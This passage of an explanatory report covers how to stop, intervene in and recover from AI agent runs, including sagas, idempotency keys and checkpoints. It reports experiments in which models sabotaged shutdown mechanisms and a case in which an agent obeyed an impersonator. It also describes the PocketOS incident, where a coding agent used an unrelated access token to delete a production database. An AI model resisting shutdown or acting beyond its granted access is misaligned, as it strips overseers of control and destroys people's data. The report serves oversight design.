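If the screen showed "Stopped" at 10:15:02, the employee might note down 30 credits and close the window. It should first show:

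> Stopping. The agent will start nothing new. Still waiting for 1 result: credit for customer 31, sent at 10:15:01.

Once the reply has arrived, it can show:

> The run stopped at 10:15:05. 22 customers are complete. Customers 23–30 have a credit and an email but no ledger entry. Customer 31 has only a credit. The other 9 are untouched.

A run is "stopping" once nothing new can start, and "stopped" once the record also contains the outcome of every request already sent. The task states in A2A and MCP, the two protocols described earlier, have no equivalent of "stopping", so a designer has to add it.

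If no reply comes within a set time, perhaps thirty seconds, the screen should change to "Stopped, 1 result unknown", and somebody should look for customer 31's credit in the billing system. Uncertainty like this is common when agents operate real software. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a program's state can be hidden, delayed or out of date, and that a tool's state may become visible only after a call to it succeeds.

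The part of the software that receives replies has to keep running after the agent stops. If both shut down together, the confirmation at 10:15:05 never enters the joined record. Revoking all the agent's permissions can also hide the outcome, because the software can no longer check whether the credit exists. Unless an attacker may be involved, it is better to revoke write permission and keep read permission.

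A cancellation doesn't guarantee that the credit will be stopped either, because it is another request and may arrive at the wrong time. If it arrives before the credit request, the billing system may find nothing to cancel and then issue the credit as usual.

Pending work can also include actions scheduled for later. If the agent had scheduled the notices for nine the next morning, the email service would send them even though the run had ended. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent, from the model to the power supply, and says of all of them, "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain." The list of pending items should therefore include scheduled actions as well as requests in transit.

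### Intervening without shutting the system down

An employee who expects that stopping a run will mean setting it all up again has a reason to wait and hope the ledger recovers. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of emergency stops. Restarting can be slow and costly, so people let a faulty process continue or find a way around it.

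Herrmann's alternative is an intervention, a temporary change after which the automated system resumes its normal work. For example, emergency-braking assistants in trucks sometimes brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead, so some drivers switch the assistant off and occasionally forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a fixed time and signal when it came back on. Herrmann says a system has "intervenability" if its interface supports the full range of such changes.

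Herrmann separates interventions from permanent changes, which he calls reconfigurations. Turning a knob on an office coffee machine to get more water in one cup is an intervention, because the next person still gets the usual amount. In the billing run, "hold this customer's email" is an intervention, and "never send an email before the ledger confirms the entry" is a reconfiguration if it also applies to future runs. The interface should make clear which one the employee is choosing. If people keep making the same intervention, Herrmann takes that as a sign that the system needs reconfiguring.

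He sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort he expects them to take. The billing examples are invented.

| Level | What the person does | In the billing run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects or interrupts something, then lets the system resume | Hold customer 23 until the ledger works |
| 2 | Changes one decision or takes over for a while | Correct customer 23's credit by hand |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the current case | Use version 1 of customer 23's contract |
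| 4 | Changes rules to explore what happens | Compare customer 23's credit under both versions |
| 5 | Changes rules for future cases | Hold all emails from customer 24 on |
| 6 | Acts on several connected processes, allowing for side effects | Delay the monthly accounts until the missing entries are in |

The levels come from a theory about how people plan their actions, not from experiments, and their order may not hold everywhere. For example, holding all later emails is at level 5 but is probably an easier decision than choosing the right version of a contract, at level 3.

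Herrmann derives requirements for the interface from earlier work with Albrecht Schmidt and from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's "golden rules" of interface design. One requirement is informative feedback, which lets people find out whether to intervene and what the effect would be, without having to remember the system's earlier state. Another is a clear division of control, which means that everyone affected should always be able to tell whether the person or the system is in charge. In the billing run, that includes the ledger's administrator, who needs to know before repairing the ledger whether a paused agent is about to send more entries.

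Interventions should also be quick to end, and their effects should be reversible where necessary. A pause meets this requirement easily, but a takeover meets it only partly, because an email the employee sends by hand is as irreversible as one the agent sends.

Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface and that no empirical studies have established what one requires. He thinks experiments would be difficult because people intervene in exceptional situations that researchers can't anticipate or reproduce. That seems too pessimistic for office software, where a researcher could plant a ledger failure much as Anthropic planted a dangerous command among routine approval requests.

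### Shared control in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft research system used in one of the trace experiments described earlier, has many of these controls. Users can step in before, during and after a task (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025).

Before starting, the system asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in the chat, and nothing runs until they accept the plan. For example, if a user asks for a Surface laptop charger and the plan is to search Amazon, a user who knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger can correct the plan before the agent starts. A plan written as code would be more flexible, but fewer people could check it.

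The user can pause the agent at any point, add instructions or work directly in the agent's browser. The agent gives up control of the browser as soon as the user intervenes. The screen then shows that the user is in control and prompts them to tell the agent about any changes. This addresses the risk of a second credit for customer 24, but only if the user remembers to mention the first one. If the plan no longer works, the system drafts a new one and asks the user to approve it.

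A guard checks every action before it happens. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, and scrolls a page without asking. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so a language model judges whether to ask. The user can also restrict the agent to a list of approved websites.

The guard would probably request approval before each of the billing agent's emails because emails are irreversible, whether or not the ledger had rejected an entry.

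Mozannar and colleagues evaluated Magentic-UI in April and May 2025. On GAIA, a set of 465 questions that may require web browsing, files and code, it matched the 38 per cent scored by Magentic-One, the team's earlier autonomous system. The best GAIA entry had reached 80 per cent by July 2025. Magentic-UI also matched Magentic-One's 27.7 per cent on AssistantBench, whose 214 questions need long web searches. On WebVoyager, which has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, it completed 72.2 per cent with GPT-4o, now two years old.

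These scores suggest that adding the controls didn't make the underlying agent worse. They don't show that the controls work, because the researchers removed the user from these tests and approved every action automatically. They studied the interactive features separately, with simulated users and in qualitative studies with real ones. People also have to notice an error before they can use a control to fix it. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study had these controls, and most of their attempts at the aquarium task still ended in a wrong answer.

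Two newer systems divide the work differently. Son and colleagues' agent shares a canvas with the designer. In Claude Code's auto mode, the model usually decides itself whether a risky action can go ahead, whereas Magentic-UI's model decides only whether to ask the user.

### A stop that doesn't depend on the agent

An employee could also type "stop" into the chat, but the model would receive this as ordinary text and might not follow it. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97 per cent of runs, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was moved to the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that should take priority over the user's messages.

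These were artificial dilemmas, and models often treat a scenario as a possible test. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of resisting shutdown was 15.8 per cent, among the lowest for the kinds of misbehaviour measured. A billing agent that ignores "stop" is more likely to have misunderstood the message or not yet processed it than to be resisting it, but whatever the cause, the employee has not stopped the run.

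Stop commands also need a check on who sent them, because an agent can obey someone who has no authority over it. In one documented case, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrative privileges.

Perez proposes acting on the program that carries out the model's requests. Because this program is ordinary software, a person can stop it whatever the model writes, for example by closing an account, revoking a key or cutting a connection. A stop button should block requests at this level instead of sending the model a message.

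The system receiving the agent's requests can also refuse further ones without help from the agent's owner. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and stopped an intrusion before it knew that the intruders were agents from an OpenAI test. Similarly, the ledger's administrator can block the agent's account without knowing who started the billing run.

### Is stopping a separate duty?

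Perez argues that lawmakers should treat the power to halt a system as a duty separate from human oversight. Oversight rules mainly cover the supervisor's role. They assign a person to watch for rare events, the task people are weakest at, and don't specify who may order a stop, on what evidence, or what happens if the stop fails. A stop also doesn't always need a person. Some aircraft systems can override the crew, and an agent's software could halt a run after the first rejected ledger entry.

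In the billing run, the administrator sees the rejections but may have no authority over the agent. California's refinery rules, adopted after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, require employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A company could similarly let the ledger's administrator pause any run that writes to the ledger, and let the employee who started the run decide whether to end it.

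A stop control only helps if people use it. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped someone else in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign led to the faster stop, but they suggest that a duty to provide a stop should also cover when and how people use it.

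Perez also analysed 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms and found no stop in 972 of them (about 80 per cent). In 35 incidents involving highly autonomous systems, a stop was possible in principle but missing. The missing part was technical in 30 and legal or institutional in the other five. This supports requiring developers to build in the means to stop such systems, but it isn't strong evidence about office agents. Only six of the 30 incidents involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots. Two language models did most of the classification, and they agreed less often about how autonomous a system was than about what had stopped it. The database also probably misses harms that someone averted quietly.

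An abrupt halt can do more damage than letting the process finish. Perez accepts this for chemical plants, where a sudden loss of power can cause the release that operators want to prevent. Plants therefore shut down in a planned order. Machinery standards also distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power.

The objection applies to the billing run too. In the example record, each customer takes about seven seconds, four of them between the credit and the email. While the ledger is working, an immediate stop at a random moment would therefore leave a customer's correction unfinished about 57 per cent of the time. Letting the agent finish that correction would avoid this and delay the stop by a few seconds. At customer 27, however, letting the agent finish would mean sending another email about a credit that isn't in the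 company's books.

The best way to stop an agent depends on the problem. If everything is working and the employee has only a vague suspicion that something is wrong, the agent should finish the current customer's work and then pause. If the next step is failing, the agent should send nothing more. If an attacker may be controlling the agent, the company should withdraw the agent's access immediately, even if that leaves some work half-finished. The interface could offer separate buttons for "Pause after this customer" and "Stop now", and let only administrators withdraw access.

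This answers the objection without refuting Perez's argument. A duty to provide a single stop button could do harm, but a separate duty to plan for stopping would require the developer to work out these cases before the run starts. They are easier to overlook under general oversight rules.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

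The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. It must supply the system in a form that lets the deployer, the organisation using it, assign people who can interrupt it. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. According to Perez, no public authority has the power to order anyone to use the built-in stop.

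Many office agents fall outside these rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, or if it is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that only corrects overcharges probably isn't high-risk.

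Under the 2026 amendment, the high-risk obligations don't apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to agents, which developers design to work largely without people.

The Act doesn't define a safe state, and Perez found no definition in any of the other 39 laws, standards and company policies he surveyed. He argues that an agent's safe state depends on which parts someone has stopped and what they preserved at each step. A company could define its billing run as being in a safe state once the agent can send nothing more, no scheduled action remains active, and the record shows the result of every request or marks it as unknown. Each customer the run left half-finished would also need a named person responsible for the repair. By that definition, the run in the timeline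 becomes safe only when somebody takes responsibility for customers 23 to 31, which is after the agent halts at 10:15:02 and the last confirmation arrives at 10:15:05.

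## Recovery: undoing, resuming and compensating

A run can stop safely and still leave work to repair. In the original billing run, which the employee stopped after customer 30, eight customers have a credit and an email but no ledger entry. No undo button could fully reverse this run, because the emails are already in the customers' inboxes.

### Five ways to recover

| Method | What it does | In the billing run |
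|---|---|---|
| Undo | Reverses one action exactly | Remove a "correction in progress" label from an account |
| Rollback to a checkpoint | Returns everything the checkpoint covers to an earlier saved state | Reload the agent's progress file from just after customer 22 |
| Retry | Sends a failed request again | Post customer 23's ledger entry again |
| Compensation | Offsets an earlier action with a new one | Charge customer 23 the amount of a mistaken credit |
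| Completion | Carries out the missing steps | Post the eight missing ledger entries |

People often use "roll it back" for any of these, which can cause expensive misunderstandings. A rollback restores only what the checkpoint saved. If the employee reloads the agent's progress file, the agent will treat customer 23 as untouched, but the credit will still be in the billing system. If the agent then resumes normally, it will credit and email all eight customers a second time.

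Compensation, unlike undo, leaves both the original action and its correction on record. For example, when a charge compensates for an earlier credit, the customer's account shows both, and the customer may have looked at the balance or spent the money in between.

### Why a database can roll back and four systems can't

If the company kept its credits and ledger entries in one database, the agent could put both changes for a customer into a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the ledger entry failed, the database would use its log to restore the old values, and no other user would have seen the credit.

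The four systems in the billing run share no such log, and none of them can finalize or cancel the others' changes. Each credit is final as soon as the billing system issues it. When the ledger rejects the matching entry two seconds later, nothing triggers a response in the billing system. In principle, systems can hold their changes open until all of them are ready, but every system has to support this, and an email service can't hold a message partly sent.

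Holding changes open is costly even inside one database. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, were concerned with transactions that last a long time, tie up the database's resources and delay shorter jobs. They proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, which they called a saga. Each small transaction becomes final when it finishes, and other work can run in between. The database system guarantees that either all of them succeed or compensating transactions run to amend the part already done. If $T_i$ is a step and $C_i$ its compensation, a saga of $n$ steps therefore ends in one of two ways:

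$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_1$$

The compensations run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. The drawback is that other people and programs can see and act on the results of a saga that later fails.

Some steps can't be compensated for. In its guidance for software architects, Microsoft calls the point of no return in a saga the pivot. If a step fails before the pivot, the software compensates for the earlier ones. Every step after the pivot has to succeed, so each should be safe to repeat. Microsoft also advises retrying a failed step before compensating for anything, and placing irreversible steps after all the critical checks.

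For each customer in the billing run, the email is the pivot and the ledger's confirmation is the critical check. The company had put the steps in the right order, but the agent sent the emails to customers 23 to 30 even though the check had failed. Those customers are now past the point of no return, where the rule in a saga is to finish the work.

### What each action allows afterwards

A designer can work out much of the recovery plan before the run by sorting the agent's actions according to whether they can later be undone, compensated for or neither.

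| Class | Example | If it was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Reading a contract | Nothing to repair, unless the agent has seen or passed on something private |
| Reversible write | Editing a draft notice | Restore the previous version |
| Compensable write | Issuing a credit, posting a ledger entry | Offset it with a new entry; both stay in the history |
| Irreversible act | Sending a notice | Write again to explain |

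The strictest definition of reversibility comes from research on automated planning, where, according to *POLAR* (2026), an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. A credit fails this test because reversing it leaves two extra lines in the account history, though most customers won't mind. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds a class for actions that are only partially compensable, which would fit a credit the customer has partly spent. The architecture would require explicit authorisation for any action that nobody can compensate for.

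Whether an action can be undone depends on the system as well as the action. If the email service holds messages for ten minutes before sending them, a notice can be cancelled during that time. Designers should therefore find out how each of the agent's tools behaves instead of guessing from its name.

Recovery also depends on knowing which actions to reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, notes that an agent often can't literally undo its outside effects because it doesn't own the things it changed. The survey recommends recording the provenance of each effect. If someone later discovers that a contract was out of date, the employee can list the credits that relied on it without rechecking all 40 customers. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey have any rollback mechanism.

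### Retrying without paying twice

Retrying is dangerous when the agent doesn't know whether the first attempt worked. In the variation where the employee presses stop a few seconds later, the credit request for customer 31 is already on its way. If no reply ever comes, the agent can't tell whether the request got lost or the billing system issued the credit and the reply got lost. In the first case, the agent should send the request again, but in the second, another request would credit the customer twice.

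An idempotency key solves this problem. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The agent's software attaches a unique key to the credit request, and the billing system stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the billing system returns the stored result instead of issuing another credit. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a standard way to send such keys over the web, but it is a draft, so a company still has to check what each of its systems accepts.

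The company also has to choose what identifies a request. If the key includes the run identifier, it will change when the employee starts a new run to repair the old one, and the billing system will treat every credit as new. A key made from the correction itself, such as "overcharge on the March invoice, customer 31", would still match. A key made from only the customer and the amount would block the second of two equal credits that the company owes.

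Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, tested how well agents handle a lost reply. They used 12 simulated business workflows, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer, and ran every trial twice from the same starting conditions. One run was normal. In the other, the outside system made the change but the confirmation never reached the agent. Their main measure counts only agents that could do the task in the first place:

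$$\text{recovery rate} = P(\text{success with the fault} \mid \text{success without it})$$

Two small open models completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs, but their recovery rate was 46.7 per cent. When the software simply retried after an error, 53.3 per cent of trials ended with a duplicated effect, such as a second charge. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, together completed 79.2 per cent of the normal runs, but with simple retrying they recovered in only 21.5 per cent of the cases that counted.

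Most of the improvement came from changing the receiving systems. When the agents' software sent idempotency keys, the two commercial models' recovery rate rose only to 33.2 per cent, because just three of the 12 workflows had a receiving system that checked them. Sah and colleagues then added the check to all 12, and the rate rose to 97.2 per cent with no duplicates. A company that wants safe retries will probably gain more by asking its software suppliers about idempotency keys than by buying a better model.

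The timing of a fault also matters. When the connection failed before anything had changed, retrying alone recovered 78.4 per cent of cases without duplicating anything. When the fault struck halfway through a change with several parts, neither retrying nor keys worked in any of the four workflows that allowed this test. Checking the outside system before retrying worked in 25.9 per cent of these cases, all from one workflow. In another workflow, a lock file left by the interrupted attempt blocked the next attempt, and the agent had no permitted way to deal with it.

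These percentages are rough. With only 12 workflows, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Gemini's recovery rate under simple retrying runs from about 3 to 44 per cent. Every run had exactly one fault, and the researchers added the check-first method after their main study. The large difference between faults before and after the change is much more reliable.

The ledger's fault in the billing run is easier to recover from than a lost reply, because the ledger returned a response. If "rejected" reliably means that the ledger wrote nothing, posting the entry again is safe.

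### Repairing the billing run

Before repairing anything, someone has to find out why the ledger rejected the entries. If the cause was a brief technical fault, they should try posting the entries again. But the ledger may have rejected them because large credits need a manager's signature, and posting them by another route would bypass that safeguard.

Suppose the problem was a technical fault, the administrator has repaired it, and the eight credits are correct. The employee can go back by cancelling what the agent did for these customers, or go forward by finishing the work.

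| | Going back | Going forward |
|---|---|---|
| Credits to reverse | 8 | 0 |
| Ledger entries to post | 0 | 8 |
| Emails to send | 8 | 0 |
| Total writes | 16 | 8 |
| Customers fully corrected afterwards | 22 | 30 |

Going back takes 16 writes, compared with eight for going forward, and leaves eight customers overcharged. To correct the overcharges, the company would then need another eight credits, eight ledger entries and eight emails. That brings the total to 40 writes, and each of those customers would have received three emails about one mistake. If the agent goes forward instead, no customer will notice the eight writes, and it can then process the ten untouched customers as planned.

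Before it posts each entry, the software should still check that the credit exists in the billing system for the expected amount and that the ledger doesn't already contain the entry.

Now suppose that the agent took the price for customers 23 to 30 from an old version of the contract and credited each of them €84 instead of €48. Posting the missing entries would make the ledger match the billing system. The joined record would then show all eight customers as finished, and the wrong amounts would be harder to find.

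Here the company has to undo earlier work first. Reversing eight credits, issuing eight correct ones, posting eight ledger entries and sending eight emails to explain the change takes 32 writes. The company could avoid eight of them by charging each customer the €36 difference instead of reversing and reissuing the credits. It will have to post more entries if the accountants want the ledger to match the billing system line by line. The first eight emails remain a problem either way, because they promised customers money that the company is now taking back. A manager might reasonably decide to let the customers keep the difference, which totals €288.

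The employee should therefore check a few of the eight amounts against the right contracts before choosing the cheaper repair.

### The newest checkpoint may be the wrong one

After a failure, software often resumes from the last state it saved. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) explains why this can be a mistake for an agent. In its example, an agent is editing a document and checkpoint A contains an approved version. The agent tries out an edit and saves it as checkpoint B, but B fails a required check. A later tool call then fails. Starting over would repeat the approved work in A, while loading B would bring back the rejected edit. The agent should resume from A if A's approval still applies and the rules permit a retry.

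Their condition has two parts. Let $K$ be the set of saved states. A state $k$ is supported if the current evidence and the company's rules allow its reuse after this particular failure. Let $R(k)$ be the set of actions the rules allow from that state, such as retrying or making a new plan. The permitted ways to continue are then

$$P = \{(k, r) : k \in K,\ k \text{ is supported},\ r \in R(k)\}$$

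The system must either choose a pair from $P$ or withhold continuation, which means halting or passing the decision to someone else. If $P$ is empty, it must withhold continuation. A saved state can lose its support before the failure, for example because an approval expires. Even a supported state may have no permitted action. The document in A may be good, but the rules may forbid a retry if the failed tool call might already have changed something elsewhere.

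The billing run shows why both parts matter. Suppose the agent's software saves its progress after every customer. The newest checkpoint, after customer 30, lists customers 23 to 30 as processed, so an agent that resumed from it would go on to customer 31 and never post the eight missing entries. The checkpoint after customer 22 is the last one at which every processed customer was complete, but resuming normally from it would duplicate eight credits and eight emails. The agent should wait until the ledger is working again, then resume from the checkpoint after customer 22 with an instruction to look up each customer's steps and carry out only the missing ones.

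Zhang and Liu tested which checkpoint to restore, using real files. A language model rewrote approved documents so that each rewrite lost something it was supposed to keep, such as a heading or a citation. This produced 20 pairs of approved and rejected versions. After a simulated timeout, one program restored the newest version and another restored the newest approved version. The model then repaired the restored version.

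| Program | Started from a permitted version | Restored the file exactly | Ended with a valid document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores the newest version | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Restores the newest approved version | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The first column follows directly from the programs' rules, so the last column is more interesting. All 40 runs ended well, so checking only the finished document would not have revealed that half of them had started from a version the rules excluded.

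The final document was fine in this experiment despite the bad starting point, because the checker tested for the exact phrase or heading that was missing and the model put it back. But a rejected version may contain other faults that no later check covers. In a business system, the agent may also act on the bad version before anyone repairs it.

A separate test with scripted tasks measured how much work checkpoints save. When the failure came at the eighth step, starting over took 16 attempts in total, while resuming from the previous checkpoint took nine. Both programs that restored checkpoints saved the same amount of work, so the benefit came from having checkpoints, not from the rule for choosing which one to restore.

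Zhang and Liu also tested decisions to stop in 36 runs. The system continued in all 12 runs where the rules required it to, and did not continue in any of the 24 where the evidence had expired or an outside effect was unresolved. In a further test, they replaced part of the software with a version that loosened its own rules. A checker that took its rules from the altered software accepted the run. A checker with an independently held copy of the rules rejected it, but only after the forbidden change had happened. This is a reason to store the billing run's approved limits where the agent's software can't edit them.

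The researchers supplied all the rules and checks. The file test used four short templates, one local file at a time and checks for exact strings. The perfect scores therefore show that the programs followed the rules they were given in small controlled tests. They don't show that a company could write good rules for its own systems, which may well be harder. For example, someone would have to decide how long a contract approval remains valid while a run is paused.

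### Can the agent work out its own repairs?

Writing a compensation for every action takes effort, so researchers have tried to automate some of the work. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley proposed GoEX, a design in which people judge an agent's action after seeing its result. It lets them undo the action where possible and limits the potential damage where it can't be undone.

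Later systems borrow more from databases. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats a whole task as one unit. The task becomes final only if it meets its conditions; otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for the intermediate effects. *POLAR* describes two working designs, SagaLLM and STRATUS. SagaLLM generates a compensating action for each step while planning the task, and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS, a group of agents that repair cloud services, has a separate undo agent with a list of everything the others have done.

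*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find both the compensating action and its inputs, and the model can get either wrong. In the billing run, the model might pick the right reversal function but the wrong credit number, and take money from a customer unaffected by the fault. For a process with three kinds of write, a person can write the compensations in an afternoon, which seems the better choice. Generated compensations make more sense for tasks whose steps nobody can list beforehand, but those are also the tasks where they are hardest to review.

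Another method is to hold changes back until the software has checked them. *Cordon* (2026) stages an agent's changes and discards them if a step fails. In 15 scripted trials without a language model, the median rollback took about four milliseconds. Rollback can be this fast because the changes, such as edits to files, are still inside the space that the software controls. An outbox applies the same principle to email by holding the billing notices until the ledger confirms each entry.

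Researchers disagree about whether a compensation needs its own authorisation. Under *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture*, a rule that permits an action also implicitly permits its compensation if the rule's condition later stops being true. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software underneath agents, would treat any compensation as a new operation that needs its own authorisation. Automatic permission is convenient for deleting a draft notice but riskier for reversing a credit. An employee who approved 40 credits hasn't agreed to reverse eight of them, the company has already told the customers about the money, and another program may have used it to settle unpaid invoices.

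### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car-rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in the staging environment, which developers use for testing, it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do so it needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave access to Railway's other functions, including deletion.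 A single request deleted the volume in nine seconds.

The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. When customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars, the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Restoring the old backup caused another problem, similar to the one in the billing run. It returned PocketOS's database to January, but Stripe, which processed its payments, still had records up to April. Stripe was still billing newer customers who no longer existed in PocketOS's database. Crane expected reconciling the records to take weeks.

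Railway later recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab differs from Crane on two points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens all had full powers and that its backups were in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab writes that Railway offered narrower tokens but didn't make the choice obvious. He also writes that Railway kept separate disaster backups off-site, and that the deletion only made the customer's own backups look unavailable on the screen.

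Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against treating this as evidence of understanding. The agent wrote it after the deletion because Crane asked for an explanation, so it is weak evidence of the cause. But it confirms that written instructions in a prompt weren't enough to prevent the deletion.

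Better visibility during the run would have made little difference. Crane was already watching from his computer as it happened, according to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), and nine seconds is too short to understand such a request and stop it. Better visibility before and after the run could have helped a great deal. A warning that the token could delete data would have kept it out of the file, since Crane says he would never have stored it there if he had known. A screen showing the off-site backups would have spared him more than 30 hours of not knowing whether the data still existed.

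An approval request would have stopped the deletion only if the reviewer had recognised the danger. The deletion request identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, and a tired reviewer might have approved "delete staging volume" as part of a staging job. A useful prompt would have shown Crane that the volume contained live customer data. It would also have had to come from Railway, because the agent was contacting Railway directly with a valid token. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

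A token that could only change web addresses would have produced an error message instead of a deletion, even if nobody was paying attention. It isn't clear that PocketOS could have had such a token, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, and only the logins for third-party apps have finer permissions. A token limited to staging would at least have protected the production data.

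Separate backups would have reduced the data loss, though they wouldn't have prevented the deletion. With a copy from the night before, stored elsewhere and under its own password, PocketOS could have lost a day of bookings instead of three months, and it wouldn't have had to wait for Railway.

The easiest protection to add already existed in Railway's dashboard, where a deleted volume stayed recoverable for 48 hours. The same deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. Railway staff had explained this difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* to another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, so deletions made there could also be undone within that time.

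The delay has since confused at least one user. In another support thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported that deletions were failing and kept repeating the command, because the volumes still appeared in the list. The deletions had worked, but the 48-hour delay had not yet passed. A label such as "deleted, recoverable until Thursday 14:00" would have prevented the mistake, and an agent reading the same list would need it just as much.

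## Does autonomy without observability raise cognitive load?

Whether an agent's hidden work raises cognitive load depends partly on what the person does about it. Woodmansee's case for better interfaces depends on the idea that autonomy adds effort when users can't see what an agent is doing. The founder of PocketOS would probably agree, since he spent more than 30 hours not knowing whether his company's data still existed. The employee in the billing run couldn't see the ledger either, but made no extra effort until customer 30 because the agent seemed to be working.

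### What cognitive load is and how researchers measure it

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on a person's attention and working memory, the small store that holds whatever they are thinking about. It differs from hours worked. An employee who clicks "approve" 120 times may have a dull hour with very little load, while ten minutes of matching 30 credits to 22 ledger entries from memory would be demanding. Load also differs from worry, since an employee can fret all evening about a run that needs no further work. But worry takes up attention too, so the two are hard to separate in practice.

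The best-known questionnaire is NASA-TLX. People rate a task they have just done on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also go through the 15 possible pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the load. If $r_i$ is the rating on scale $i$, from 0 to 100, and $w_i$ is the number of times the person chose that scale, the overall score is

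$$\text{TLX} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and average the six ratings. Either way, frustration counts towards the total, so an employee who is annoyed with the ledger can score higher without having more to keep in mind.

Other researchers measure how quickly people react to a signal, such as a tone. Slow reactions suggest that something else is occupying them, but bored people also react slowly.

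A third method is to give people a secondary task and measure how much of it they complete. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* gives the example of someone guiding a robot past obstacles while counting birds in the trees. If a new interface lets the person count more birds without slowing the robot, the robot must need less attention. In an office version, the employee might sort invoices while supervising the billing run.

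These measures alone cannot show whether employees found supervision easy or weren't supervising at all. An employee who ignored the agent completely would also report little effort, react quickly to the tone and sort plenty of invoices. Researchers therefore also have to plant errors and measure how often people catch them.

### The argument in steps

The claim that hidden autonomy raises load rests on three premises:

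1. The person who delegated the task stays answerable for the result.
2. Whatever they can't see, they have to remember, guess or check by hand.
3. That takes more attention than reading a good status display.
4. So an agent that works out of sight raises the person's load.

The conclusion compares a hidden agent with a visible one, not with having no agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that correcting one overcharge by hand takes five minutes, so correcting 40 takes 200 minutes. Checking a hidden run might take 30 minutes and a visible one three. The hidden run takes ten times as long to check, but it still saves the employee 170 minutes compared with making the corrections by hand.

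An automated aid can also add to people's workload. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about operators of industrial plants and aircraft, cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help than without it. They still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer was extra work. The employee would have the same extra work if they recalculated all 40 credits before letting the agent issue them.

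### Answerable people don't always check

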